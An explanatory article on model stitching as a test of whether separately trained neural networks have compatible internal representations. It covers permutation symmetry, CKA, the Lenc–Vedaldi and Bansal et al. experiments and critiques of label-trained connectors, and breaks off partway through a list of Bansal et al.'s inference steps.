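# Model Stitching as a Test of Whether Neural Networks' Representations Are Compatible

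## Layers, representations and why two networks cannot simply be plugged together

Model stitching is a technique for comparing trained neural networks. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small connecting map, then measures how well the hybrid performs the second network's task. If the second network's later layers work nearly as well on the first network's intermediate results as on those of their own network, the two networks would seem to represent their inputs in compatible ways. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers. Others have since applied it to language models and used it to build working networks from parts of existing ones, and they disagree about what a successful stitch proves.

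### Networks as chains of layers

A feedforward neural network is a function made of simpler functions, its layers, which run one after another. A network $f$ with $m$ layers is the composition $f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, where the symbol $\circ$ means that the function on the right acts first. A typical layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a second vector called the bias, and puts each entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

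$$f_i(x) = \sigma(W_i x + b_i).$$

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs are good.

If we cut the chain after layer $i$, the layers before the cut turn an input, such as a photograph, into a vector of activations with one entry for each unit (or neuron) of layer $i$. This vector is the input's representation at layer $i$. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a thousand photographs form a cloud of a thousand points. In a plain chain, the layers after the cut receive only this vector, so they cannot use any information about the photograph that it omits.

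Comparing two such clouds involves maps between their spaces. A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix, so each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the input coordinates. An affine map does the same and then adds a constant vector. An orthogonal map is a linear map whose matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and it preserves all distances and angles. The simplest orthogonal maps are permutations, which only reorder the coordinates.

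### The same computation in different coordinates

A very small network shows why the order of coordinates matters. Let $g$ receive two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and give a positive output when the first is the larger. It has two hidden units, both with the common nonlinearity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - h_2.$$

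On the input $(5, 2)$, the hidden representation of $g$ is $(3, 0)$ and its output is 3. Let $f$ be a copy of $g$ with the two hidden units and their output weights swapped, so that its output is $-h_1 + h_2$. On $(5, 2)$, the hidden representation of $f$ is $(0, 3)$, but its output is still 3, and the two networks give the same output on every other input too.

Plug the hidden layer of $f$ straight into the output layer of $g$, however, and the result is $0 - 3 = -3$. The hybrid has the sign wrong here and for every other pair of unequal numbers. Nothing is missing from the representation, since the 3 is there, in the wrong slot. A permutation matrix between the halves puts it back:

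$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the output is 3 once more.

The same holds for hidden layers of any width. Because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, reordering before it or after it comes to the same thing, and because $P^\top P = I$ one may insert that product between two layers without changing anything, as *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) sets out:

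$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) = (W_2 P^\top)\,\sigma(P W_1 x + P b_1).$$

The right-hand side is a different set of weights for the same function. This is the permutation symmetry of neural networks, and it applies to each hidden layer independently. A single layer of 64 units has 64!, or about $10^{89}$, equivalent orderings. Random initialisation favours none of them, so two training runs that reach the same solution will almost surely have its units in different orders. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that plugging one network into another with nothing in between fails even when the two are identical up to a permutation.

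Networks that compute the same function can also differ in the scale of their hidden units. Suppose that $f$ also multiplies the incoming weights of its second hidden unit by ten and divides that unit's output weight by ten. With ReLU units the function is again unchanged, but the representation of $(5, 2)$ is now $(0, 30)$, and the permutation that worked before yields an output of 30. Correcting this takes a more general linear map that swaps the entries and divides one of them by ten. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such function-preserving changes for networks with one hidden layer. All of them act on the activations by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, and the more units a network has beyond the minimum its function requires, the more room there is for them.

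Two networks' representations may also differ by a rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, observe that when the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, as they usually do, applying a fixed orthogonal map to the activations a network trains on does not change the distribution of training trajectories. This is not true of arbitrary linear maps. In a layer of ReLU units, the nonlinearity still ties each unit to its own axis. That tie is absent in the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture of current language models. The residual stream is a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) to which every block adds its output. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of a 70-million-parameter language model, identical except for their random seeds,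 and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder (a tool that re-expresses activations as combinations of a learned dictionary of features) trained on one copy reconstructed another's activations less accurately than always guessing their mean. After a single fitted rotation, it did nearly as well as on the copy it was trained on. This is a single-author preprint on small models, and McCann leaves open whether the finding holds for models with ten billion parameters or more.

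Plugging halves together directly also works badly for networks of ordinary design. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their initialisation, with no connector, and measured the cross-entropy between the hybrid's predictions and those of the intact second network. Cross-entropy is a loss that grows as a prediction puts less probability on the right answer. Averaged over layers, it was 6.99 for a ten-layer convolutional network and 4.69 for ResNet-20, a standard small image network. Both networks sort pictures into ten classes, and a classifier that gave every class the same probability would score $\ln 10$, about 2.3. The hybrids did worse than this because they put high probability on wrong classes, like the toy network with its flipped sign.

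### Whether separately trained networks are alike inside

We can't tell from that failure alone whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way, because merely reordering the units is enough to cause it. The question is what differences remain after allowing for such changes of coordinates. *Convergent Learning* (2015) examined an early version of this question by testing how closely two networks could be aligned just by permuting the units of one. Bansal and colleagues describe two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each training run produces its own internal representations, which are incompatible with those from other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations.

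There is also evidence for some convergence outside stitching. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision models into interpretable dimensions and found that many of these dimensions recur across models. But the Taskonomy models, each trained on a single narrow visual task, scored uniformly low on this measure of recurrence.

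The answer has practical consequences for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it and usually studies one model at a time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which different models implement the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the encodings converge too. If strong universality holds, a detailed finding about one model should carry over to others fairly easily. If only weak universality holds, researchers can expect to find the same kind of mechanism in other models but may have to locate it again in each one.

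Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* with eleven language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of their tools was a sentiment probe, a direction in activation space along which positive reviews lie further than negative ones. For all 110 ordered pairs of models, they built the probe in one model, fitted a linear map from its representations to the other's on unlabelled text, and used the map to transfer the probe. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred probe classified 81.7% of reviews correctly, against 89.5% for a probe built in the target model. Adding unlabelled reviews to the text raised its accuracy to 89.6%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. A second tool, which scores candidate answers for correctness, behaved similarly and recovered 88% to 98% of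 the target's own gain under the better map. The models' representations therefore correspond, at least along the directions the probes use. But a single direction is a tiny part of a representation, and two models could share it while differing in much else.

### Three senses of "similar"

Much of the disagreement about stitching comes from people meaning different things by similarity, and it helps to keep three senses apart.

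*Structural similarity* means that two networks' activations have similar geometry. For example, in both networks, the activations for photographs of cats might be close to those for photographs of dogs and far from those for photographs of lorries.

*Functional similarity* is likeness of usefulness to a later computation. If the later layers of one classifier still name the animals correctly when they receive the other's representation through a simple map, the two representations are functionally similar. (The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) uses "functional" differently, for comparisons of networks' final outputs.)

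*Informational similarity* means that representations encode similar patterns in the input. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) gives the example of networks that identify birds. A network that identifies them by song captures different information from one that identifies them by appearance. Two visual networks also capture different information if one relies on shape and the other on plumage, even if all of these networks name the species correctly.

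Networks can be similar in one sense but not in another. In the toy example, the copy with the rescaled unit computes exactly the same function as the original but has a different geometry. Theiss and colleagues studied tiny networks that compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and found that overparameterised networks implementing an identical function could have nearly uncorrelated geometries. They also found that networks implementing different functions could have highly correlated geometries.

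The usual structural measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks, and put the representations in two matrices $X$ and $Y$, one row per input and one column per unit, with each column's mean subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

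where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how well the pattern of similarities among the inputs in one network matches the pattern in the other. Orthogonal maps and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged; stretching some directions more than others does not. For the toy network on four inputs whose differences $x_1 - x_2$ are 3, 1, −1 and −3, the swapped copy scores exactly 1 against the original, and the copy that is both swapped and rescaled scores about 0.85, although all three compute the same function. Kornblith and colleagues checked the measure by asking whether it could pair up corresponding layers of identically built convolutional networks from different initialisations. It did so 99.3% of the time, where the best rival managed 45.4%. The result has held up only in part: Balogh and Jelasity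 (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, measured 96% for ResNet-18 image classifiers but 35% for small vision transformers.

### The stitched model

Stitching measures functional similarity. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the layers of $f$ up to and including layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ for the layers of $g$ after layer $j$. The stitched model is

$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}.$$

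The sender is the network $f$, which supplies the early layers, and the receiver is $g$, which supplies the later ones. The map $T$ between them is the connector; most papers call it a stitching layer. It takes vectors from the sender's activation space at layer $i$ to the receiver's at layer $j$, and the two spaces need not have the same number of dimensions. The weights of both networks stay frozen, and only $T$ can change. Plugging the halves together directly is the same as setting $T$ to the identity. In the toy example, the right $T$ was the permutation $P$.

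Nobody knows the right $T$ in advance for two networks from separate training runs, so a researcher has to choose a family of permitted maps and fit one from data. If the family contains only permutations, networks that differ by a harmless rescaling will fail the test, but if it contains maps powerful enough to learn the task themselves, almost any sender will pass. Researchers usually compromise on affine maps. They then score the stitched model by its stitching penalty, which is the difference between its loss and the intact receiver's loss.

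Sending $f$'s representation into $g$ and sending $g$'s into $f$ are separate tests, and one can succeed where the other fails, for example when one representation contains everything the other does and more. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore formally defines two representations as functionally similar only if a good connector exists in each direction.

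## The first stitching tests on convolutional networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether separately trained convolutional networks really differ or only appear to. They called their stitched models "Franken-CNNs".

### Why the existence of a map proves nothing

Let $\phi$ and $\phi'$ be two representations, each a function that turns an image $x$ into a vector. Lenc and Vedaldi call them equivalent if there is a map $E$ such that

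$$\phi'(x) \approx E\,\phi(x) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

Here $\phi$ is the sender up to its cut, $\phi'$ is the receiver up to its own cut, and $E$ is the connector.

Taken literally, the condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose $\phi$ is invertible, so that different images always give different vectors and an inverse $\phi^{-1}$ recovers the image. Then we can choose $E = \phi' \circ \phi^{-1}$, and

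$$E\,\phi(x) = \phi'(\phi^{-1}(\phi(x))) = \phi'(x)$$

exactly, whatever $\phi'$ happens to be. This connector rebuilds the photograph and runs the receiver's early layers on it. In the extreme case $\phi$ is just the list of pixel values, and a raw image file comes out equivalent to every neural network there is. Nor is invertibility far-fetched, since some image descriptors that engineers designed by hand are approximately invertible.

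Lenc and Vedaldi saw this and focused on the structure of $E$ instead. It should be simple, for example linear, because the components that use a representation in practice are usually simple too, such as a linear classifier or the linear filters of the next layer. The same $E$ must also work for all images.

### A bank of filters as the connector

The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid over the image, with one number per channel at each position. The third convolutional layer of AlexNet, the network that Lenc and Vedaldi used as their receiver, has a 13-by-13 grid with 384 channels, or 64,896 numbers. An unrestricted linear map between two layers of this size would need about 4.2 billion weights. Lenc and Vedaldi instead used a bank of linear filters, in which each output channel is a weighted sum of the input channels at and around the same position, with the same weights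 everywhere on the grid. If the filters look at a single position, they need only 384 × 384, or 147,456, weights. If the two grids differ in size, the connector also has to resize the sender's grid.

The connector learns from the classification task. With both networks frozen, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_k,\; g_{>j}(E\,f_{\le i}(x_k))\big)$$

over $E$ alone, where $y_k$ is the correct label of image $x_k$ and $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss. At no point does the procedure compare the connector's output with the receiver's own activations.

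Lenc and Vedaldi made this choice because of an experiment on geometric transformations, in which a single network took both roles. AlexNet misclassified 43% of ordinary photographs and about 75% of the same photographs flipped upside down. They looked for a linear map on its activations that would undo the flip. They fitted some maps by regression, to match the activations for the upright photographs, and others on the classification loss. Up to the second convolutional layer, the regression maps did about as well at classification and needed fewer images. From the third layer on, the maps trained on the classification loss had a much lower classification error, although the regression maps still reconstructed the activations significantly more accurately. So a low reconstruction error does not always predict good classification. The experiment did not test pairs of different networks, and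 researchers later disagreed about which training signal suits a stitching test better.

### ImageNet and Places networks joined to AlexNet

AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, most of them objects. Lenc and Vedaldi took three senders of similar design, one also trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture of the two. They cut sender and receiver after the same convolutional layer and trained the connector on ImageNet images. The table gives the hybrids' top-1 error, the percentage of photographs for which the highest-scoring class is wrong. The intact AlexNet has a top-1 error of 43%.

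| Cut after convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on Places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

With the identity map in place of a trained connector, the error exceeded 99%, about the same as guessing. With a trained connector, all three senders' first layers did as well as AlexNet's own. The Places network fell behind in later layers, and at the fifth its stitching penalty was 22 points, compared with 7 for the sender trained on ImageNet. Lenc and Vedaldi took this to mean that early layers hold generic image codes and later ones become specific to the task. Even the worst hybrid classified 35% of the photographs correctly, so they concluded that all these representations are compatible to some extent. That claim is weaker than it sounds because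 the connector was trained on ImageNet's labels, and the 35% may mean only that features for telling kitchens from beaches are of some use for telling dogs from lorries.

### Coverage in one direction

The definition above requires a map from $\phi$ to $\phi'$ but none back. Any $\phi$ would therefore count as equivalent to a $\phi'$ that gave every image the same vector. Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) corrected this in an extended journal article with the same title, which appeared in print in 2019. In that article, $\phi$ *covers* $\phi'$, written $\phi \to \phi'$, if a suitable map from $\phi$ to $\phi'$ exists, and the two are equivalent only if each covers the other. Coverage captures the idea that $\phi$ contains at least as much information as $\phi'$.

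They first tested stitching inside a single network, a close variant of AlexNet with an error of 42.5%. When they cut the network and stitched it back together at the same place, the perfect connector was the identity, but they started the connector from random values and trained it as usual. The error was between 43.0% and 45.9%, depending on the layer. *Representation of spatial transformations in deep neural networks*, Lenc's doctoral thesis (2018), gives the full tables. The procedure can therefore add up to about three points of error even when a network is stitched to itself, which is about the same as the three-point penalty at layers 2 to 4 for the sender trained on ImageNet.

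Stitching layers at different depths worked better in one direction than the other. When the fifth convolutional layer was stitched to the layers after the second, so that the image's information passed through layers three to five twice, the error was 47.7%. When the second layer was stitched to the layers after the fifth, skipping layers three to five, the error was 79.2%. In general, deep layers covered shallow ones of the same network, but not the reverse. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that a linear map can "undo" the effect of several layers, but when they tried to map activations all the way back to pixels, the error stayed above 94%.

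The deep-to-shallow result may not show that the connector restored the second layer's activations. A connector trained on labels only has to produce input that the remaining layers classify correctly, and the fifth layer has already largely separated the classes. Later researchers found stranger results when stitching across depths, which made this reading harder to dismiss.

### AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50

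In the journal article, Lenc and Vedaldi also stitched networks with different architectures. VGG-16 is deeper and more accurate than AlexNet. ResNet-50 is deeper still and has residual connections, which add the input of each group of layers to that group's output. Because the layers of different networks don't correspond in any obvious way, Lenc and Vedaldi tried many combinations. The table gives the best hybrid for each pair of networks.

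| Sender → receiver | Intact receiver's error (%) | Lowest hybrid error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → VGG-16 | 28.5 | 41.7 |
| VGG-16 → AlexNet | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 28.5 | 31.4 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 24.6 | above 90 |

Replacing AlexNet's last convolutional stage with VGG-16's improved performance by 7.6 points, a negative stitching penalty. AlexNet covered VGG-16 only partially. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded from these results that deeper and larger representations tend to cover shallower and smaller ones, but the reverse is often not true.

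Lenc and Vedaldi also concluded that the size of a layer's grid predicts compatibility better than its depth does. The tables in the thesis partly support this. For each of the five ResNet-50 layers they tried as senders, the best entry point into VGG-16 was a layer whose grid had the same size or differed by a factor of two. But grid size isn't the only factor, because among AlexNet's consecutive layers with equal grids, neighbours still fitted better than distant layers. The connector also favours equal grids, since going from a 27-by-27 grid to a 13-by-13 one keeps only the nearest positions and discards about three quarters of them. They acknowledge that resizing may shift the scores.

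Two results in the thesis suggest how large this effect can be. When the sender was VGG-16 up to its last convolution and the receiver was AlexNet after its last pooling step, the error was 99.9%. When the sender also included VGG-16's last pooling step, the error was 34.9%. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the grid, so it cannot add information. The output of the sender that failed therefore already contained everything the successful hybrid used, but the connector either could not extract it or did not learn to.

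The most striking result in the table is that no VGG-16 layer covered any ResNet-50 layer. Lenc and Vedaldi guessed that VGG-16's features are incompatible because it lacks residual connections. They did not test this guess, and they describe the failure as one "with our method". The two representations may be incompatible, but the result would look the same if the connector had been fitted poorly.

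### What a working hybrid was taken to prove

Lenc and Vedaldi treat two representations as equivalent if the hybrid performs as well as the original network. This inference assumes that the receiver's late layers work well only on activations much like those they normally receive. The flip experiment had already given some reason to doubt this, since the maps that classified best were not the ones that came closest to the right activations. The inference also assumes that a linear connector is too weak to solve the task on its own. Reading a bad hybrid as a lack of coverage further assumes that training found the best connector available.

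McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, objected to the use of labels, which in their view "amounts to a newly-trained network". They proved a result that shows how bad the problem can get at the last layer, where only a linear classifier remains. Write the sender's class scores as $C_A f_A(x)$ and the receiver's as $C_B f_B(x)$, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the last-layer features and $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the classifiers' weight matrices. If the receiver has more features than there are classes and the rows of $C_B$ are linearly independent, then $C_B$ has a right inverse $C_B^{+}$, with $C_B C_B^{+} = I$. Now take the linear connector $M = C_B^{+} C_A$:

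$$C_B M f_A(x) = C_B C_B^{+} C_A f_A(x) = C_A f_A(x).$$

The hybrid reproduces the sender's scores exactly, so it has the same accuracy. $f_B$ appears nowhere in the derivation, so the receiver's features could be random numbers. The connector computes the sender's scores and maps them to inputs for which the receiver's classifier outputs those same scores. The proof does not apply to cuts in the middle of a network, where nonlinear layers follow, but it shows that high accuracy after a linear map does not prove that the features are similar.

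To prevent this, McNeely-White and colleagues fitted the connector without labels or classifier weights. They used ridge regression, which minimises the distance between $M f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ with a penalty on large weights, over the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. The work extended an earlier paper by Draper, Beveridge and McNeely-White (2020), *Inception and ResNet features are (almost) equivalent*, which compared two classifiers of very different construction, Inception-v4 and ResNet-v2-152. Inception-v4's features, mapped into ResNet's classifier, gave 79.57% accuracy, slightly more than ResNet's 78.70%. In the other direction the accuracy was 76.35%, about four points below Inception's 80.4%. Like VGG-16, Inception-v4 has no residual connections, which counts against the explanation offered for VGG-16's failure, at least at the last layer.

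Across ten networks, the median loss from mapping was 1.90% of the sender's accuracy and the worst was 11.6%. The stitching penalty, by contrast, compares the hybrid with the receiver. An eleventh network with random, untrained weights served as a control. Mapping trained features into its classifier gave accuracy at the level of guessing. The connector in the proof would have given the sender's full accuracy there, so the regression evidently did not find that connector. With the untrained network as sender, accuracy reached 5.47% at most.

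McNeely-White's master's thesis, *Same data, same features*, concludes from the ten-network comparison that the choice of training set may matter more than the choice of architecture. The Places results also suggest this, but all ten networks had learned the same 1,000 classes, and features that feed linear classifiers for the same classes can be expected to line up. McNeely-White and colleagues therefore turned to face recognition, where a system compares the feature vectors of two photographs instead of choosing from a fixed list of people. They fitted linear maps between four networks that differed in architecture, training photographs or both, using 2,700 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person. The fitting therefore used identity labels, but not the answers for the test pairs. Features mapped from one network into another lost at most 1.0% of their accuracy at deciding whether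 two new photographs showed the same person. Without a map, the decisions were close to random.

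## Measuring the cost of a stitch, and the claim that good networks learn alike

Lenc and Vedaldi compared each hybrid's error with that of the intact receiver and drew conclusions about each pair separately. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues defined a measure based on this comparison and used it to argue for a much more general claim, that successful networks learn to represent their inputs in similar ways. Like Lenc and Vedaldi, they trained the connector on labels, so the objection that McNeely-White and colleagues had raised in 2020 could also be raised against their work.

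### The stitching penalty

Fix a sender cut after layer $i$, a receiver cut after layer $j$, and a family $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted connectors. The best loss the stitched model can reach is

$$\mathcal{L}_j(f_{\le i};\, g) = \inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}\big),$$

where $\inf$, the infimum, is the lowest value that the loss can approach as $T$ ranges over the family. The stitching penalty is this value minus the loss of the intact receiver:

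$$\mathcal{L}_j(f_{\le i};\, g) - \mathcal{L}(g).$$

In most of the experiments, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification error on test images, so a penalty of 3 points means that swapping in the sender's layers causes three more mistakes per hundred images.

Bansal and colleagues write that the sender's representation is at least as good as the receiver's own early layers if the penalty is "non-negative". This must be a sign error, because a positive penalty means that the swap increased the loss. The penalty should be zero or negative. They use the sign correctly elsewhere, where a better sender gives a negative penalty and an untrained one gives a high penalty. The error remains in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

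Nobody can search a whole family of connectors, so Bansal and colleagues train one connector by gradient descent on the training images and measure its error on the test images. Apart from sampling noise, this method can only overestimate the true penalty. A low measurement proves that a good connector exists, but a high one may just mean that training failed to find it. This is how Lenc and Vedaldi could measure a penalty of up to about three points for a network stitched to itself, where the true penalty is at most zero.

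For convolutional networks, the connector is a bank of filters like Lenc and Vedaldi's, each covering a single grid position, with a normalisation step before and after it to ease training. For vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, the connector is a linear map applied to each token separately. Bansal and colleagues chose these connectors so that the stitched model would have the same architecture as the receiver. Widening the filters from one position to as many as nine by nine hardly changed the error for two ResNet-18 networks, although other changes to the set of allowed connectors can alter the conclusion.

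### A sender that has learned nothing

A connector trained on labels might learn the task instead of merely aligning two representations. To test for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched a ResNet-18 with random, untrained weights into one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They ran the same control on ImageNet. If the connector could learn the task by itself, the penalty would have been low even with an untrained sender. Instead, the penalty was high, and it was highest at the deep cuts.

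At the early cuts, however, the untrained sender had a low penalty. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a trained network's early layers behave much like random ones, and note that CKA also rates the two as similar there. The penalty is probably low because a random convolution scrambles a picture without destroying much of it, and the receiver still has most of its trained layers to process the result. Whatever the reason, a low penalty at an early cut is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. It counts only to the extent that it is lower than the untrained sender's at the same cut.

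### Between plugging in and retraining

Bansal and colleagues describe stitching as a "happy middle" between two other tests of a representation. Plugging the sender's layers straight into the receiver is too strict, as the reordered toy network showed. Full fine-tuning, which also retrains the receiver's later layers, is too lenient. When Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained ResNet-164 and trained new later layers on top, the results could not reliably distinguish the untrained layers from trained ones, because the later layers could make up for a poor start.

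A linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on one layer's representation to see how easily the classes can be read off it. In early layers the classes are still hard to separate linearly, so an early layer of an excellent network will generally score lower than a late layer of a mediocre one. Probes also don't test whether one network can use another's representation. Stitching replaces the probe with the receiver's own later layers, which are nonlinear and already trained, so it can compare early layers.

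### What stitching can register and CKA cannot

Bansal and colleagues recommend stitching over CKA partly because CKA is symmetric in $f$ and $g$, so it can indicate that two representations are far apart but not which is better. The stitching penalty can be low or negative in one direction and high in the other. A penalty of three percentage points of error on CIFAR-10 is also easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8.

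They also give a thought experiment about useless features. Take a representation and append 1,000 coordinates of random noise to it. CKA drops, although the enlarged representation contains everything that the old one did. How far it drops depends on the case. If the original has 512 uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance and the noise also has unit variance, then with many inputs

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{512}{512 + 1000}} \approx 0.58.$$

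A linear connector can give the noise coordinates zero weight, so the penalty stays at zero. Conversely, shuffling all the positions in a convolutional layer's grid leaves CKA unchanged because it is an orthogonal map, but it destroys the spatial layout that the next layers rely on. A connector that acts on each position separately cannot undo the shuffle, so the penalty should rise.

The stitching penalty ignores features that are useless for the task, so it depends on which task is chosen. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this. In the preprint, they called stitching a "much better suited tool" than similarity measures, but they softened this in the NeurIPS version to say that it *can* be better suited in various scenarios.

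### Stitching connectivity

Suppose that $f$ and $g$ have the same architecture, with $L$ layers. For each $i$ from 0 to $L$, let $S_i$ be the stitched model made of the first $i$ layers of $f$, a trained connector, and the remaining layers of $g$. Then $S_0$ is $g$ itself and $S_L$ is $f$, and the sequence

$$S_0, S_1, \ldots, S_L$$

leads from one network to the other by replacing one more layer at each step. Since a linear map followed by a convolution is again a convolution, the connector can merge with its neighbour, and every model along the way has the original architecture. The two networks are stitching-connected if all of these models have a test loss comparable to that of the intact network.

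Bansal and colleagues conjecture that two networks of the same architecture will nearly always be stitching-connected if both are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from independent random seeds, on independent samples from the same data distribution. SGD is the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. The conjecture is limited to "natural" architectures and data distributions. Bansal and colleagues label it informal, and they do not say which architectures are natural or how large a loss still counts as comparable.

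The conjecture is interesting because a network with many more weights than it needs can fit its training set in exponentially many ways, even if we count reorderings of the units as the same solution. Some of these ways amount to memorising particular images. If SGD keeps arriving at solutions whose layers are interchangeable, it has a strong bias toward such solutions. Earlier work had found a related property, mode connectivity, which means that a path of low loss, usually a curved one, joins two trained networks in the space of weights. Stitching gives a short list of models instead of a continuous path, but each model is easy to interpret.

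To test the conjecture, Bansal and colleagues trained two networks from different seeds for each of six architectures: ResNet-18, versions of it with half and double the width, the deeper ResNet-164, a plain five-layer convolutional network, and a vision transformer with twelve blocks. They trained the transformer on five million synthetic pictures resembling CIFAR-10, and did all the stitching on CIFAR-10. At every cut, the stitched model's error was within about 3 points of the intact networks' error, while the CKA between such pairs varied and could fall to 0. They found a similar result for networks trained on separate halves of the data or other disjoint sets. But one pair per architecture on one small dataset is not much support for a claim about almost all the solutions that SGD reaches.

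### Different training, compatible layers

Bansal and colleagues derive two predictions from the "Anna Karenina" scenario. Layers from networks that succeed in different ways should work together, and a better network's layers should improve a worse one. Neither prediction should hold if networks are "snowflakes".

For the first prediction, they compared supervised networks with self-supervised ones, which learn from unlabelled pictures. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same photograph similarly. Only a linear classifier on top then learns from labels. They used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by SimCLR and two other self-supervised methods, SwAV and DINO. Most networks, including the supervised one, were about 75% accurate, and SimCLR reached 68.8%. As senders, all the self-supervised networks could be stitched into the supervised one at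 every layer, with a penalty of at most 5 points.

A smaller experiment shows most clearly how stitching and CKA can disagree. Bansal and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and another with labels. Across layers, the CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, lower than between two supervised networks with different seeds. The stitching penalty was at most 3 points in either direction, in the same range as for a change of seed. They conclude that the representations differ only superficially, in directions irrelevant to classification. But these results don't show how superficial the difference is, because sorting pictures into ten classes uses very little of what a picture contains, and directions irrelevant to that task could be a large part of the representation.

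Bansal and colleagues also trained senders on worse labels. One learned only to tell objects from animals, and others learned from CIFAR-10 labels of which 10%, 50% or 100% were random. They stitched the first half of each sender's layers into a network trained on the correct ten classes. These layers did about as well as the receiver's own, except when the sender's labels were all random. This result adds to the untrained control by showing that training can also leave layers in a state that the receiver can't use. The later layers did depend on the labels, so they limit their claim of similar representations when the training differs this much.

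### More data, more epochs, more width

The second prediction is about quality. A network trained on more examples might learn quite different features from a poorly trained one. For instance, the weaker network might rely on the presence of sky and the stronger one on furry ears. In that case, the stronger network's layers would be useless to the weaker network, whose later layers couldn't decode their features.

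Bansal and colleagues found the opposite with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They took a receiver trained on 10,000 pictures and gave it senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000. The sender trained on 25,000 improved the receiver, making the penalty negative. The amount of data made little difference in the first few layers, but in the middle layers the sender trained on fewer pictures did much worse. From this they predicted that some layers need less data than others. They trained the layers near the input and the output on 5,000 pictures, froze them, and trained only the middle layers on the full set. The result came within 2 points of ordinary training according to the paper's main text, or about 3 according to its appendix.

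Training time and width followed the same pattern. A network trained for 80 passes through the data (epochs) improved when it received layers from one trained for 160, and the early layers converged sooner than the late ones. Layers from a network of double width improved narrower networks, but narrower layers did not work as well in the wide network. CKA measures only how far apart two representations are, not which is better. It fell as low as 0 between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 pictures, although layers from the better network improved the worse one.

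A negative penalty is less informative at a deep cut than at a middle one. Near the output, the sender has already done most of the classifying, so a better sender can raise the hybrid's score by passing on its answers, as in McNeely-White and colleagues' proof for the last layer. Gains at middle cuts are harder to explain this way because the receiver still has to do much of the classifying.

### From a low penalty to a similar representation

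Bansal and colleagues don't set out their inference step by step, but it rests on the same assumptions as Lenc and Vedaldi's and appears to run as follows:

1. Some connector from a simple family gives the stitched model about the same loss as the intact receiver.
2. The connector is too weak to do the task, so the hybrid's success must come from the sender's representation and the receiver's later layers.
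3. The receiver's later layers do well only on activations like those that its own early layers produce.
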